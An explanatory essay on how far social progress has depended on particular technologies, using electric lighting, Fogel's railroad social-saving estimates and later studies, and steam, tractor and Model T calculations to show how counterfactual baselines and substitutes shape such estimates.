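# How far social progress depends on particular technologies

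## What it means for progress to depend on a technology

People live longer, earn more and go hungry less often than they did two centuries ago, and popular histories credit much of this to particular inventions such as the steam engine, the railroad and electric light. The gains may not have depended on those inventions, because people might have reached much the same level of welfare by another route, or reached it a little later. Historians study this question to explain the past, and economists have tried to quantify the dependence. The question also matters today because some people want to slow or stop technologies that they think could cause human extinction, including advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and everyone would then lose the benefits of those technologies. Estimating that loss requires knowing how much worse off people would be, for how long, and whether somebody else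 would have supplied the technology anyway.

If nobody had developed electric light, people in a large city in 1900 would mostly have done the same things after dark. According to Hannah's *The Global Supply of Lighting in 1900*, the kerosene lamp was the most important modern source of artificial light that year, while Paris and London, the best-lit cities, favored gas. Gas lighting had recently improved. *The Artificial Lighting Available to European and American Museums, 1800–1915* (Nye, 2019) describes the Welsbach mantle of 1885, a fitting of metal oxides that glows white in a gas flame and gave six times as much light from the same gas. Americans had more than 10 million of these burners by 1900, and Nye thinks there was still a case for either gas or electricity then.

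An outcome *depends counterfactually* on a technology if, without the technology, the outcome would not have occurred, or would have been smaller or later. The *baseline* is the assumed world without the technology, including whatever people would have done instead. A *substitute* is another way of doing the same job, at a different cost or quality. For the city of 1900, the baseline is a city with gas and kerosene lamps, so it would be a mistake to compare electric light with darkness. Gas light was still worse than electric light. Coal gas blackened ceilings and gave off sulphur and ammonia, and in an 1892 test that Nye reports, its light had about 2 percent of the green in daylight, so painted landscapes looked washed out.

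Even in this simple case, the two technologies were not independent. Gas engineers improved their lamps because they were losing customers to arc lights, the intense electric lamps used in streets and department stores. Without any electric light, the gas lamps of 1900 might have been worse. The date also matters, since gas was a close substitute for electric light in 1900 but a poor one by 1915. Tungsten filaments reached the market around 1910, and Nye judges that by 1915 incandescent electric light was decisively the best form of illumination.

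Social progress here means gains in income, length of life, freedom from hunger, and rights. Each has to be assessed separately, because a technology can matter a great deal to one and hardly at all to another. A technology's output can also grow far more than its contribution to any of them. According to *Seven centuries of energy services*, British income per head in 2000 was 15 times its level in 1800, while the use of artificial light per head was 6,500 times greater. People did not become 6,500 times better off from the extra light, because the first lamp in a dark room helps far more than the fortieth.

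### Four claims that people run together

Someone who calls electric light essential to the modern city could mean that it contributed to some gain, such as longer evening trade. They could also mean that the gain would never have come without it, or that it brought the gain sooner. Or they could mean that cities need electric light now.

Evidence for one kind of dependence is often poor evidence for another. Department stores took up arc lights quickly, which is good evidence that the lights contributed, but the stores had used gas before that, so it is poor evidence that the lights were necessary. A modern hospital could not go back to gas and keep anything like its present standard, because its buildings, equipment and habits grew up around cheap electric light. That does not show what a hospital of 1900 would have lost without it. Probably the most common error in the subject is to infer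 that we could not have got here without a technology from the fact that we could not do without it now.

The difference between contributing to progress and being necessary for it shows most clearly when there is a backup. Suppose an engineer builds a pump that brings clean water to a town and prevents 20 deaths a year for fifty years, or 1,000 in total. A rival, working independently, is one year behind with an equally good pump. Without the engineer, the rival's pump would have prevented all but the first 20 deaths. The engineer's pump therefore caused the whole gain, since it supplied the water people drank, but was necessary for only a fiftieth of it. Real inventors are sometimes this close, as when Edison and Swan developed the incandescent lamp at almost the same time.

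David Lewis built the best-known theory of causation on counterfactuals, and backup causes have been a problem for it from the beginning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out his 1973 version. If *c* and *e* are distinct events that both happened, *e* causally depends on *c* if and only if *e* would not have occurred had *c* not occurred. For Lewis, this counterfactual is true if some possible world that lacks both *c* and *e* is closer to the actual world than any world that lacks *c* but has *e*. He normally holds the past fixed until just before *c*, so one may not reason backward from a missing electric lamp to a missing science of electricity, and then forward to a missing telegraph.

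Dependence in this sense is enough for causation, but Lewis saw that causation does not require it. Two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. The death does not depend on the first assassin's taking aim, because the second would have shot instead, yet she clearly caused it. Lewis therefore defined causation by a chain of dependence. The bullet in mid-flight depends on her having aimed, and the death depends on the bullet, since the second assassin has by then given up his shot, so her aim caused the death.

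Whether the repair works for the pump depends on what the rival does. If he gives up when he hears of the first pump, he is like the second assassin, and there is a chain. If he carries on and finishes a year later, the case is closer to one that the philosopher Ned Hall devised, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle stood. The shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any point in its flight, because Billy's is on its way throughout, so there is no chain.

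Lewis revised the theory in 2000 to cover such cases. In the revised version, one event influences another if changes in the first would change *whether, when or how* the second happens, and one event causes another if a chain of influence connects them. If Suzy had thrown a moment sooner, the bottle would have broken sooner. Critics replied that this theory counts too many things as causes. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. We would ordinarily say that the rain caused the delay but not the fire.

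If an inventor has a rival one year behind, it seems about right to say that the inventor made the technology arrive one year earlier. Someone who has to decide about a technology mainly needs to know how large a difference it makes and when, which doesn't require settling the philosophical debate over the word "cause".

### How finely to describe the technology

How much difference a technology's absence would make depends on how broadly the technology is defined. Without James Watt's improved steam engine, eighteenth-century mine owners would still have had older engines that burned more coal, and other engineers would still have been trying to improve them. Without any steam power, factories would have fallen back on water wheels and horses. Without any inanimate source of power, including wind and water, only muscle would have been left. The question "what if there had been no steam engine?"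 is loose enough to cover all three cases, and a writer can make steam look trivial or indispensable by choosing among them.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr makes a similar point about knowledge. In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, Mokyr (2001) grants that particular inventors may be replaceable, but he sees nothing inevitable about the background knowledge of nature that each of them needs. Many sociologists of science have held that progress is close to inevitable, so that the history of steam would have been only marginally different without Watt. Mokyr thinks this answers the wrong question. He would ask whether other cultures would eventually have made the light bulb if the West had never discovered electricity, and his answer is basically no. Without the Industrial Revolution, he expects that trade and good government would have brought spells of feeble growth, which wars or population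 pressure would then have undone.

The evidence for that last claim is thin. Mokyr offers Afghanistan, North Korea and Burma as rough approximations of a world in which the West never rose, but he concedes that they are a selected sample and that the West affected them anyway. War and dictatorship also kept these countries poor, and North Korea has power stations and a nuclear program, which makes it an odd stand-in for a world that never learned about electricity. These weak examples don't undermine his conceptual point that a person is easier to replace than a device, and a device is easier to replace than the knowledge that many devices depend on.

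Each decision usually has a level of description that fits it, but no one level is correct for every decision. A government considering a ban on one product should imagine the world without that product but with all similar products still on sale. If it is considering stopping a whole line of research, the similar products would go too, so the estimate has to be larger.

### Rules for imagining the world without it

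Political scientists have done most of the work on what makes a counterfactual sound. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin published six criteria in 1996, which Levy (2015) describes in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* as the first systematic set. A counterfactual should specify exactly what changes and which outcome is in question. The principles that connect the two must be consistent with each other and with the change, a condition called cotenability. The counterfactual should alter as few established facts as possible, and be consistent with both well-established theory and well-established statistics. The connecting principles should also have implications that can be checked against other evidence.

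A counterfactual should change as little of history as possible, which is harder with technologies than with politicians. In *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, Lebow (2000) distinguishes "plausible" worlds from "miracle" worlds. His plausible case is Archduke Franz Ferdinand surviving his visit to Sarajevo in 1914, which requires only that his car keep to the planned route. His miracle case is a Cold War without nuclear weapons, which the political scientist John Mueller had used to argue that the weapons did little to keep the peace. Removing the bomb would require rewriting a century of science and politics. Lebow adds that a plausible change might still have altered when the bomb arrived, and this surely holds for most inventions. A few deaths and bankruptcies could have delayed the light bulb by ten years, but for it never to arrive, every laboratory in the world would have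 had to keep missing it. Lebow still thinks miracle worlds are useful for testing theories and for judging whether a development was a blessing, even though they fail any real-world test of likelihood.

One also has to specify how the technology goes missing. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, illustrates this with breakfast. If there is no oatmeal in the kitchen because he skipped the shopping, there is probably no bread either, but if his children ate the oatmeal, he has bread. He recommends removing only the oatmeal and leaving the rest of the kitchen unchanged. Lebow thinks such "surgical" changes are unrealistic because causes interlock. For instance, Mueller keeps the Cuban missile crisis in his world without nuclear weapons, yet Khrushchev would have had little reason to ship conventional missiles to Cuba. The two positions are easier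 to reconcile for technology than for diplomacy. Removing the light bulb for five years while keeping dynamos and motors is an acceptable simplification, but removing electricity for a century while keeping everything else is not.

The baseline can include only substitutes that people of the time could have conceived and carried out. Some historians have argued that prompt public health measures would have greatly reduced deaths from the Black Death in the fourteenth century. Lebow answers that towns would first have had to recognize that human action could affect the spread of disease, and then have had the authority to restrict travel and trade against the wishes of merchants. Large-scale quarantine against plague came only in the eighteenth century. A substitute must also be cotenable with the absence of the technology, meaning that it could still have arisen without it. Competition from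 electric light drove the gas companies to the gas mantle, so anyone who removes electric light and keeps the mantle on schedule must explain what else would have driven them to it. The same problem arises with replacements for the railroads.

Long chains of reasoning are weak even when every step looks reasonable. Lebow calculates that a conclusion that depends on five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of being right, has only about a 3 percent chance of being right. Claims about how society would have developed without an invention are therefore much safer for the first decade than for the first century.

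### Whether anyone can test such claims

Many historians have rejected counterfactual reasoning. E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as "parlour games", and Levy summarizes the underlying worry that writers choose their turning points arbitrarily, speculate about what follows, and arrive at the conclusions they already favored. Levy accepts that counterfactuals cannot be tested empirically in any direct way, since the world they describe does not exist. DeMartino (2021) extends the complaint to economics, where he finds no dependable method for identifying the one correct counterfactual.

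The usual reply is that nobody can call something important without relying on a counterfactual. Levy points out that nearly all causal statements imply one. Someone who credits electric light with the growth of evening trade is also making a claim about evening trade without it, and leaving that claim unstated only protects it from criticism. Lebow notes that Carr himself treated Stalin as having hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently under someone else. Levy makes an exception for claims that a cause was *sufficient* for a result, because they imply nothing definite about what happens without that cause. But people who call a technology important rarely mean only that it was sufficient.

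This reply shows that counterfactuals are unavoidable, but not that anyone gets them right. Some counterfactuals rest on good data. The historian Jay Winter estimated British losses in the First World War by age group. He used prewar life insurance records to project what death rates would have been in 1914–18 without a war, then compared them with the actual rates. His projection extends a well-measured trend by a few years. No comparable records exist for estimating what the twentieth century would have been like without electricity.

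How a question is worded can also change the answer. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when every more violent ending became impossible. The two questions logically have the same answer, but the experts saw substantially more room for a different outcome when they considered the second. This alone is reason for some suspicion when an expert is confident that a technology was, or was not, indispensable.

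### A small calculation

Suppose a technology gives people 40 units of welfare a year and the best substitute gives them 30. The technology is worth 10 units a year, because the other 30 were available without it. Suppose also that if its actual inventors had failed, others would have supplied it 15 years later. The total that depends on those inventors is

10 units a year × 15 years = 150 units.

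After that the two worlds are the same. A historian who keeps crediting the inventors with 10 units a year will have credited them with 1,000 units after a century, and one who also ignores the substitute will have credited them with 4,000. If a rival is only one year behind, the inventors' contribution falls to 10 units.

The 150 units are a *cost of delay*, the welfare people lose when a technology arrives late but does arrive. The calculation assumes that the technology's advantage over the substitute stays at 10. If the substitute improves steadily and closes the gap over the 15 years, the loss is about 75. If the gap widens steadily from 10 to 30, as the gap between gas and electric light widened after 1900, the loss is about 300. The calculation also assumes that the late technology arrives as good as the early one would have been by then. If people can improve a technology only by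 using it, the late version starts 15 years behind, and the loss continues until it catches up.

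## How economists estimate a world without railroads

The 10 units a year in that calculation are invented. For a real technology, someone has to estimate what the substitute would have cost. Economists have done this most thoroughly for nineteenth-century railroads, using freight rates and tonnages that governments published at the time.

Their usual measure is the *social saving*, the extra cost of doing in a given year exactly what people did with the technology, but without it. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, gives the formula:

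social saving = (old unit cost − new unit cost) × quantity used after the innovation

If an innovation cuts the price of something from $10 to $8, and a million people a year buy it at the new price, the social saving is $2 million a year. Economists usually express this saving as a share of national income. The saving can include benefits that aren't counted in the national accounts, such as the hour a fast train saves a vacationer.

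The formula uses the quantity of freight moved after the innovation, so people in the imagined world without railroads have to move every ton the railroads moved, at the pre-railroad price, even if they would rather have moved less. This seems to overestimate what people would lose, as the economist who introduced the measure intended.

### Why universal use proves little

In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, the economist Fogel (1962) attacked the belief, shared by most historians of the time, that the railroad was indispensable to American growth. They credited it with the westward movement of farming, the rise of the corporation and the pattern of cities. Much of their evidence was that railroads had gone everywhere and taken over the traffic.

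Fogel thought this evidence showed very little. If rail freight had cost 1 percent less than canal freight and had been identical in every other way, every shipper would have switched and the canals would have gone out of business, but the country would have saved only 1 percent of its freight bill. Chicago Booth Review's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* (2013) makes the general point that when one technology displaces another, we learn that it had a cost advantage but not how large the advantage was.

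Stanley Lebergott argued that if railroads and waterways both survived in competition, neither can have been cheaper, so the social saving must have been zero. That would follow only if the two were perfect substitutes, which they were not, because boats could not run in winter.

### The United States in 1890

Fogel began with long-distance farm freight: the wheat, corn, beef and pork that nine primary markets in the Midwest supplied to 90 secondary markets in the East and South (Donaldson and Hornbeck, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, 2013). Boats were slower than trains and northern waterways froze for about five months a year, so he added the cost of holding extra stocks. He assumed that a boat took a month longer than a train, although he thought the real difference was less than a week. He also checked whether the waterways could carry the extra freight. The Erie Canal carried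 3.2 million tons in 1890 and could have carried 10 million. Freight diverted from railroads might have raised the total to as much as 13 million, but he pointed out that the larger canal New York later built could have handled it.

He estimated the social saving on this freight at about 1 percent of national income, with waterways as the alternative. If wagons had been the only alternative, the railroads would have saved more than a third of national income. The value of the same railroads could therefore vary by a factor of thirty or more, depending on the alternative.

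Freight between farms and the primary markets was harder to estimate, because some farms would not have existed without a nearby railroad. Hauling their crops by wagon would have cost more than the crops were worth, sometimes many times more. Applied strictly, the formula counts the full cost of those wagon trips as a loss from not having railroads. This overstates the loss, because a railroad cannot be worth more to a field each year than the field's crops.

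In his 1964 book, Fogel made two estimates, which he called alpha and beta. The alpha estimate assumes that every shipment must still be made. The beta estimate lets people adapt by giving up some remote farmland, improving more roads, and digging 37 more canals totaling 5,000 miles. Fogel planned these canals from detailed topographical maps and documented their routes and gradients, so readers who dispute the result can check any particular canal. Leunig considers this explicitness the most appealing feature of the approach.

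The largest item in the beta calculation is lost rent on farmland more than 40 miles from navigable water, about $154 million a year. Fogel assumed that farmers would have abandoned all of this land without railroads. Higher transport costs on the remaining land came to at most $94 million. He then extrapolated rather crudely from farm goods to all freight to get an upper figure of 4.7 percent of gross national product (GNP), the value of everything a country's residents produce in a year. He left passenger travel for others to estimate.

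Later writers quote several different numbers as "Fogel's estimate". They are compatible, because they cover different freight and allow different amounts of adaptation.

| Share of national income or GNP, 1890 | Freight | What people do without railroads |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% | Long-distance farm freight, preliminary 1962 estimate | Use existing waterways |
| 0.6% ($73 million) | Long-distance farm freight, later estimate | Use existing waterways |
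| 2.1% ($248 million) | Farm to primary market | Use wagons and existing waterways, abandon remote land |
| 2.7% ($321 million) | All farm freight, the sum of the two rows above | As above |
| 1.8% ($214 million) | All farm freight | Also adapt further, including by digging the new canals |
| 4.7% | All freight, no passengers | Extrapolated from farm goods |

Other scholars have reached different numbers with the same method. Albert Fishlow, who studied American railroads independently in the 1960s, still maintained in 2000 that the true freight figure for 1890 was at least 10 percent. Leunig treats both men's assumptions as legitimate, so even the method's best practitioners can reach estimates that differ by a factor of two.

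Fogel and Fishlow agreed that the saving came mainly from replacing wagons, which accounted for 85 percent of it in Fogel's alpha estimate. Fishlow found that the busy trunk lines accounted for only 8 percent of the total saving, since they mostly ran where water transport was already good. The most valuable railroads were obscure ones that replaced long wagon hauls.

If substitutes matter this much, railroads should have been worth more in countries with poor waterways. *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology* (Crafts, 2004) collects estimates that mostly fit this prediction. The freight saving was 4.1 percent of GNP in England and Wales in 1865, 18 percent in Brazil in 1913 and 31.5 percent in Mexico in 1910. But it was only 4.6 percent in Russia in 1907, and Leunig reports 0.5 percent for China in 1933. A railroad system can save much only if it is large and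 busy, and these countries may have built too few lines. The estimates are also fragile. One for Spain in 1912 fell from 18.5 percent to 7 percent when a later researcher found that the gap between road and rail rates was much smaller than people had thought.

### How much less people would have shipped

J. Hayden Boyd and Gary Walton objected in 1972 that people buy less of something when it costs more. Economists normally measure buyers' gains by *consumer surplus*, the most they would have paid for a good minus what they did pay. Suppose that when the product's price fell from $10 to $8, the number of buyers rose from 700,000 to a million. The original buyers each gain $2, or $1.4 million in total. The 300,000 new buyers valued the product at between $8 and $10, so if their valuations are evenly spread, they gain $1 each on average. The total gain is $1.7 million, compared with a social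 saving of $2 million.

The difference is small here because the price fell by only a fifth. For larger falls it depends on the *elasticity* of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases drop when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is constant at *e*, and the old price was *r* times the new one, then

gain in consumer surplus ÷ social saving = (r^(1−e) − 1) ÷ [(1 − e)(r − 1)]

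When *e* is exactly 1, this becomes ln(r) ÷ (r − 1). Consumer surplus is then 69 percent of the social saving if the old price was double the new one, 40 percent if it was five times the new one, and 26 percent if it was ten times. James Foreman-Peck estimated that stage coaches had cost passengers in England and Wales at least eight times as much as trains, with an elasticity of 1.3. On his figures, the social saving from passenger railroads in 1865 would be 4.5 times the gain in consumer surplus.

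So the measure is least reliable for inventions that make something much cheaper and create demand that hardly existed before, which are usually the inventions people most want to know about. For minor improvements to widely used goods, the choice of measure makes little difference.

Fogel accepted the criticism in *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (Fogel, 1979), agreeing that researchers should estimate elasticities rather than guess at them. According to Leunig, an elasticity of 1 would have cut Fogel's agricultural figure by 28 percent and Fishlow's freight figure by 48 percent. But lower figures support Fogel's argument that the railroads were not indispensable. If an exaggerated figure was still small, the true one had to be smaller. This defense works for that argument, but it doesn't establish how much the railroads were worth.

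The formula can also err in the other direction, because it omits improvements in quality unless someone puts a price on them. Rail passengers often paid higher fares than they would have paid on older transport because they wanted the speed. Comparing fares alone would suggest that the railroad had made them worse off. Crafts therefore thinks economists should treat rail travel as a new good, with a value that does not depend on any fall in price. Electric light was similarly better in quality than gas for people who wanted to see the colors of a painting accurately.

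### Prices, costs and imaginary canals

Peter McClelland objected that society saves resources when the cost of transport falls, but Fogel had data on prices rather than costs. If a railroad company cuts its rates while its costs stay the same, shippers gain what the company's owners lose, and there is no overall saving. If the company instead charges far more than its costs, the published rates understate the saving.

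A cartel fixed the railroad rates on wheat in 1890, so they may have exceeded marginal cost, the cost of carrying one more load. In his 1979 reply, Fogel calculated that if rates did exceed marginal cost, the agricultural saving from railroads would rise from 1.78 to 1.93 percent of GNP. Monopoly was less of a problem on the canals, since New York's state canals had 4,749 registered boats at the start of 1883 and almost as many owners. But public money kept canal rates down, and in 1889 American canals earned only 1.3 percent of what they had cost to build. Fogel raised his water rates to allow for this.

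Canals might also have become congested or more expensive if they had carried everything. Fogel calculated that doubling the cost of the new canals would add 0.1 percentage points to the agricultural saving, and that digging another 5,000 miles of parallel canals because rivers were too shallow would add another 0.1. He also pointed out that canal traffic doubled between 1859 and 1863 with almost no lasting effect on rates. These replies to McClelland seem adequate to me, because his objections can change the estimate but cannot raise it from 2 percent to 20.

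### Gains outside the railroads

Paul David's potentially much larger objection was that social saving covers only the direct users of transport. Cheap transport also lets a factory sell to a whole country, and a bigger factory may have lower costs per unit. This is a *spillover*, a gain to people or industries other than the technology's direct users. David suggested that spillovers could be ten times the social saving.

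He gave no example of an industry where this had happened. Leunig offers the retailer Sears, which by 1897 sent out a 786-page mail-order catalogue and needed fast, reliable delivery to customers all over the country. Canal boats would have been little use for this. Examples like this show that David was right in principle, but we can't tell from them how large the total was.

Fogel tried to put an upper limit on the additional loss from lost economies of scale. He thought the strongest case for such a loss was Bessemer steel, which large plants made cheaply and railroads bought in quantity for rails. Even if the country would otherwise have had only the more expensive open-hearth steel, the additional loss was at most $7 million, or 0.06 percent of GNP. For farming, he noted that moving $214 million of resources into transport would have shrunk the industry by about 7 percent. Zvi Griliches's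 estimates for American manufacturing in the 1950s imply fairly weak economies of scale. If farming had been similar, a 7 percent contraction would have raised its unit costs by less than 1 percent.

More recent work makes the omission look larger than Fogel allowed. Firms that use transport and have some market power produce less than would be best for society, and cheaper transport leads them to produce more. Crafts reports that this effect added about 10 percent to the benefits of transport improvements in Britain in the late 1990s. He also cites simulations in which firms gain from clustering together, and the full benefit exceeds the traditional estimate by as much as half. Both figures are far below David's factor of ten, but they don't describe the United States in 1890.

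### Measuring the effect through land values

Economists can now use digital maps and county records to estimate effects that Fogel had to assume. Donaldson and Hornbeck reason that because farmland cannot move, its price should reflect how cheaply its crops can reach buyers.

In one study, economists first mapped American railroads and waterways and computed the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties. They used these routes to calculate each county's *market access*, which rises when trade with other counties becomes cheaper, especially if those counties have many people and few other trading partners nearby. They then compared counties between 1870 and 1890 and found that a 1 percent rise in market access went with a rise of about 1.1 percent in farmland values. Finally, they deleted every railroad from the 1890 map, recalculated market access, and estimated how far land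 values would fall.

Companies built railroads where they expected growth, so a county that got a railroad and prospered might have prospered anyway. Economists can avoid this problem by measuring market access, which also changes when companies lay track several hundred miles away. Donaldson and Hornbeck got similar results both when they relied on those distant changes and when they controlled for a county's own track.

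An early version of "Railroads and American Economic Growth" estimates that without railroads, American farmland would have lost 63.5 percent of its value, equivalent to an annual loss of 3.4 percent of GNP. The version published in 2016 puts the annual loss at 3.2 percent, a little above Fogel's 2.7 percent for the same sector. The agreement is reassuring because the methods are quite different, but it is less impressive than it looks, because an estimate based on farmland alone cannot be large. Even if all American farmland had become worthless, the annual loss would have been only 5.35 percent of GNP.

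Donaldson and Hornbeck disagree with Fogel mainly about canals. Fogel thought the extra canals he proposed would offset 30 percent of the loss on freight between farms and primary markets. Donaldson and Hornbeck find that these canals would have offset only 13 percent of the total loss, and better country roads about 20 percent.

Fogel asked whether a farm was within 40 miles of water, and the canals he proposed brought many farms inside that limit. But in 1890 the average wagon trip from a farm to a rail shipping point was only 10 miles. A sparse canal network could put most farmers within 40 miles of cheap transport and still leave them far from it, and every extra mile by wagon was expensive.

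### Why the social saving may be too low

Earlier estimates all assumed that the rest of the economy worked efficiently. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) drops this assumption and estimates a much larger loss.

The social saving can overstate or understate the loss from removing railroads. Suppose a mill sends a load of flour by rail for $10, and the next-best route would cost $30. The load adds $20 to the social saving. But if the mill makes only $5 on the load, it would stop sending the flour without the railroad and lose $5 rather than $20. This is why Fogel could call his figure an upper bound. Now suppose the mill's suppliers charge $25 more than it costs them to produce what the mill buys for that load. When the mill stops, they lose that $25 as well, so the total loss is $30, which is more than the $20 in the social saving.

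A *market distortion* is a gap between what extra inputs produce and what they cost society. It can come from markups, as in the example, or from firms being unable to borrow. Where such gaps exist, the economy produces too little, and anything that makes it produce more brings a gain that freight bills don't include. Cutting back on transport then causes a loss of its own, which reverses Fogel's reasoning that the more people could cut back, the less they would lose without railroads.

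Hornbeck and Rotemberg looked for these gaps in the US Census of Manufactures. Manufacturers' spending on materials, labor and capital averaged about 80 percent of their revenue, so an extra dollar of inputs brought in roughly $1.25. Railroads increased production in counties that had these gaps but did not shrink the gaps.

The estimated national loss depends on how many people would have lived in the United States without railroads. If the population in 1890 had been the same, productivity would have been 5.5 percent lower. This is in addition to the direct transport loss, for which the two economists use Fogel's estimate of 2.7 percent, so the total is about three times his. If instead people could have stayed away until American workers were as well off as they were with railroads, the population would have been 66 percent smaller and productivity 26.7 percent lower. That is roughly 12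 years of growth in American manufacturing productivity, which was rising about 2.2 percent a year. If only immigrants and their American-born children, about a third of the population, had been absent, the loss would have been 14 percent.

These are losses to the American economy, and the larger ones overstate the loss to humanity. Most of the people missing from the United States in the 27 percent scenario would have lived and worked elsewhere. The fixed-population scenario seems more relevant to human welfare, but its productivity figure doesn't capture the full effect. Workers' welfare falls by 32.7 percent in that scenario, because people crowd into the places with water transport, where labor produces less and goods cost more.

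Hornbeck and Rotemberg's result depends on the gaps being real. Any business cost that the census missed would look like a gap, and if there were no gaps, their method would always put the additional loss at zero. They also had no comparable data on farming, so they assumed that each county's farms had the same gaps as its factories. If only manufacturing had gaps, the estimate falls from 26.7 percent to 16.5 percent, which is still several times Fogel's figure. I would treat the exact numbers as uncertain, but the argument that a social saving is not automatically an upper bound is sound, and it applies to any widely used technology.

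Extra canals do no better in this analysis than in the previous one, reducing the loss only from 26.7 to 23.5 percent, or by about an eighth. If railroads had existed but charged twice as much, the loss would have been only 8.7 percent.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg also estimated what would have happened if the railroad network had stopped growing earlier. Productivity in 1890 would have been 2.6 percent lower with only the railroads of 1880, 9.9 percent lower with those of 1870, and 15.6 percent lower with those of 1860. These estimates allow for a fall in population, so they are comparable to the 26.7 percent loss without railroads. A network ten years out of date would therefore have reduced productivity in 1890 by about a tenth as much as having no railroads.

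Swisher's *Reassessing Railroads and Growth* gives a still larger estimate. It models the years 1830 to 1861 and lets profit-seeking companies decide which routes to build. In the middle of the range of outcomes, output is 45 percent lower with canals alone and 49 percent lower with railroads alone than with both. Canals and railroads complement each other in this model because each is cheaper to build in different terrain. The result would make canals at least as indispensable as railroads, which few historians have claimed. Part of the loss arises because private companies in the model fail to coordinate, whereas in reality state governments financed important canals. But Fogel chose the canals in his baseline himself, and the model gives reason to ask whether anyone would have built them.

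### Steam, tractors and the Model T

Economists have calculated social savings for a few other technologies. Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that all the steam engines in Britain in 1800 were worth about 0.2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything produced within a country in a year. James Watt's improvements accounted for about half of this. By the same method, Dan Bogart found that turnpikes, the improved toll roads of the period, were worth at least 1.65 percent of national income in 1815. The turnpike figure is about eight times the steam figure, mostly because steam engines were not yet widely used in 1800.

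*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that Britain had 35,000 horsepower of steam and 120,000 of water power in 1800. Steam only drew level with water around 1830. Early engines burned about 30 pounds of coal for a given amount of power. Watt's needed 12.5 pounds, high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century needed 2. By 1907 Britain had 9.7 million horsepower of steam and only 178,000 of water.

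Crafts calculates the value of improvements to the steam engine between 1870 and 1910. In constant prices, a horsepower of steam cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Multiplying the £3.9 difference by 9.659 million horsepower gives about £37.7 million, or 1.8 percent of GDP. Nobody seems to have estimated what Britain would have lost in 1910 with no steam at all. The figure would be much higher than in 1800, because by 1910 there was far too much steam power for rivers to replace, and wind and horses were more expensive still.

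Steam is a standard example of a *general-purpose technology*, one that starts with much room for improvement and eventually has many uses, which encourage further inventions. The productivity gains from such technologies tend to come late. Crafts finds that steam engines and railroads together added only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1830. They added 0.2 points a year between 1830 and 1850, and 0.38 points a year at their peak between 1850 and 1870, some eighty years after Watt's steam engine. A social saving calculated early in the life of such a technology will be small, however important the technology later becomes. Crafts leaves out spillovers, which he thinks were negligible before 1850 but perhaps considerable afterward, when smoother and more efficient engines helped factories to grow and cluster.

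The estimate for farm tractors is larger than Fogel's for the railroads. In *Engines of Growth*, Steckel and White (2012) asked what it would have cost American farmers to grow the crops of 1954 with horses and mules. Tractors saved labor directly and freed the land and labor that had gone into feeding draft animals. Steckel and White put the social saving at $29.2 billion, or 8 percent of GNP. They take this as evidence against the view, which Fogel had supported, that no single innovation matters much by itself.

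Steckel and White may be right, but their baseline allows for less adaptation than Fogel's. Fogel assumed that people without railroads would have dug more canals and improved roads. Steckel and White assume that without tractors, farmers in 1954 would still have had only the sources of power available in 1910, though someone would probably have developed a better alternative to mules in those 44 years.

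Leunig adds a quick estimate for Henry Ford's production line. Between 1909 and 1916 the price of a Model T fell from $1,146 to $360 in 1916 dollars, a saving of $786 per car. Ford sold 577,036 of them in 1916, which gives a social saving of $453 million, or about 1 percent of US GDP. Leunig regards this figure as unusually solid because we know what the car cost just before the production line and don't have to imagine an alternative. But the estimate assumes that all 577,036 buyers would have paid $1,146. With a price elasticity of demand of 1, the formula for consumer surplus cuts the gain to a little over half, and demand for cars was probably more elastic than that.

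An invention's value can also differ widely between countries in the same year. Gerben Bakker estimated that cinema saved 2.3 percent of GDP in the United States in 1938, 1.37 percent in France and only 0.32 percent in Britain. Live entertainment was much cheaper in Britain than in the United States, so British audiences had a better substitute for film. The French kept going to live theater because most films were in English.

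### Why growth accounting gives larger numbers

Many widely quoted claims about how much a technology contributed to growth come from *growth accounting*. Economists divide the growth of output into a part due to more capital, a part due to more labor, and a remainder:

growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labor's share × growth of labor) + growth of total factor productivity

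*Total factor productivity* is output per unit of all inputs combined, and its growth is the part of output growth not due to growth in capital and labor. Growth accountants estimate the contribution of railroads by adding total factor productivity growth in the railroad industry to the growth that came from investment in track and trains. Crafts finds that railroads contributed 0.26 percentage points a year to British labor productivity growth between 1850 and 1870, with 0.14 from total factor productivity and 0.12 from investment.

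Only the first of these corresponds to a social saving. Without railroads, investors would have put their money into something else and earned an ordinary return on it, so the economy would not have lost the 0.12. Growth accountants include it because they are asking how much railroads contributed to growth, whereas Fogel was asking how much growth depended on them. This distinction accounts for nearly half of the total here, though it can seem minor in the case of the water pump.

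For information and communications technology (ICT), the two methods differ by about as much. Growth accountants put its contribution to US growth at 1.29 percentage points a year in 1995–2000, while the social saving for 1992–99 came to 0.59 points a year. Some of the gap is due to the different periods. The gap is widest in Ireland, where the figures are 3.82 and 0.39. Ireland made a great deal of computer equipment, but most of the benefit went to buyers abroad through falling prices.

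Foreign buyers also shared the gains from British cotton during the Industrial Revolution. About half of the industry's output typically went abroad, and its price relative to other goods fell by more than four-fifths between 1770 and 1841. Crafts cites Knick Harley's calculation that the growth of the cotton industry made Britain better off by a little over 11 percent of its 1841 income. The estimate would have been 25 percent if Harley had not allowed for the fall in export prices. Much of the difference went to foreigners, who got cheaper cloth.

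## Alternatives before adoption and dependence after it

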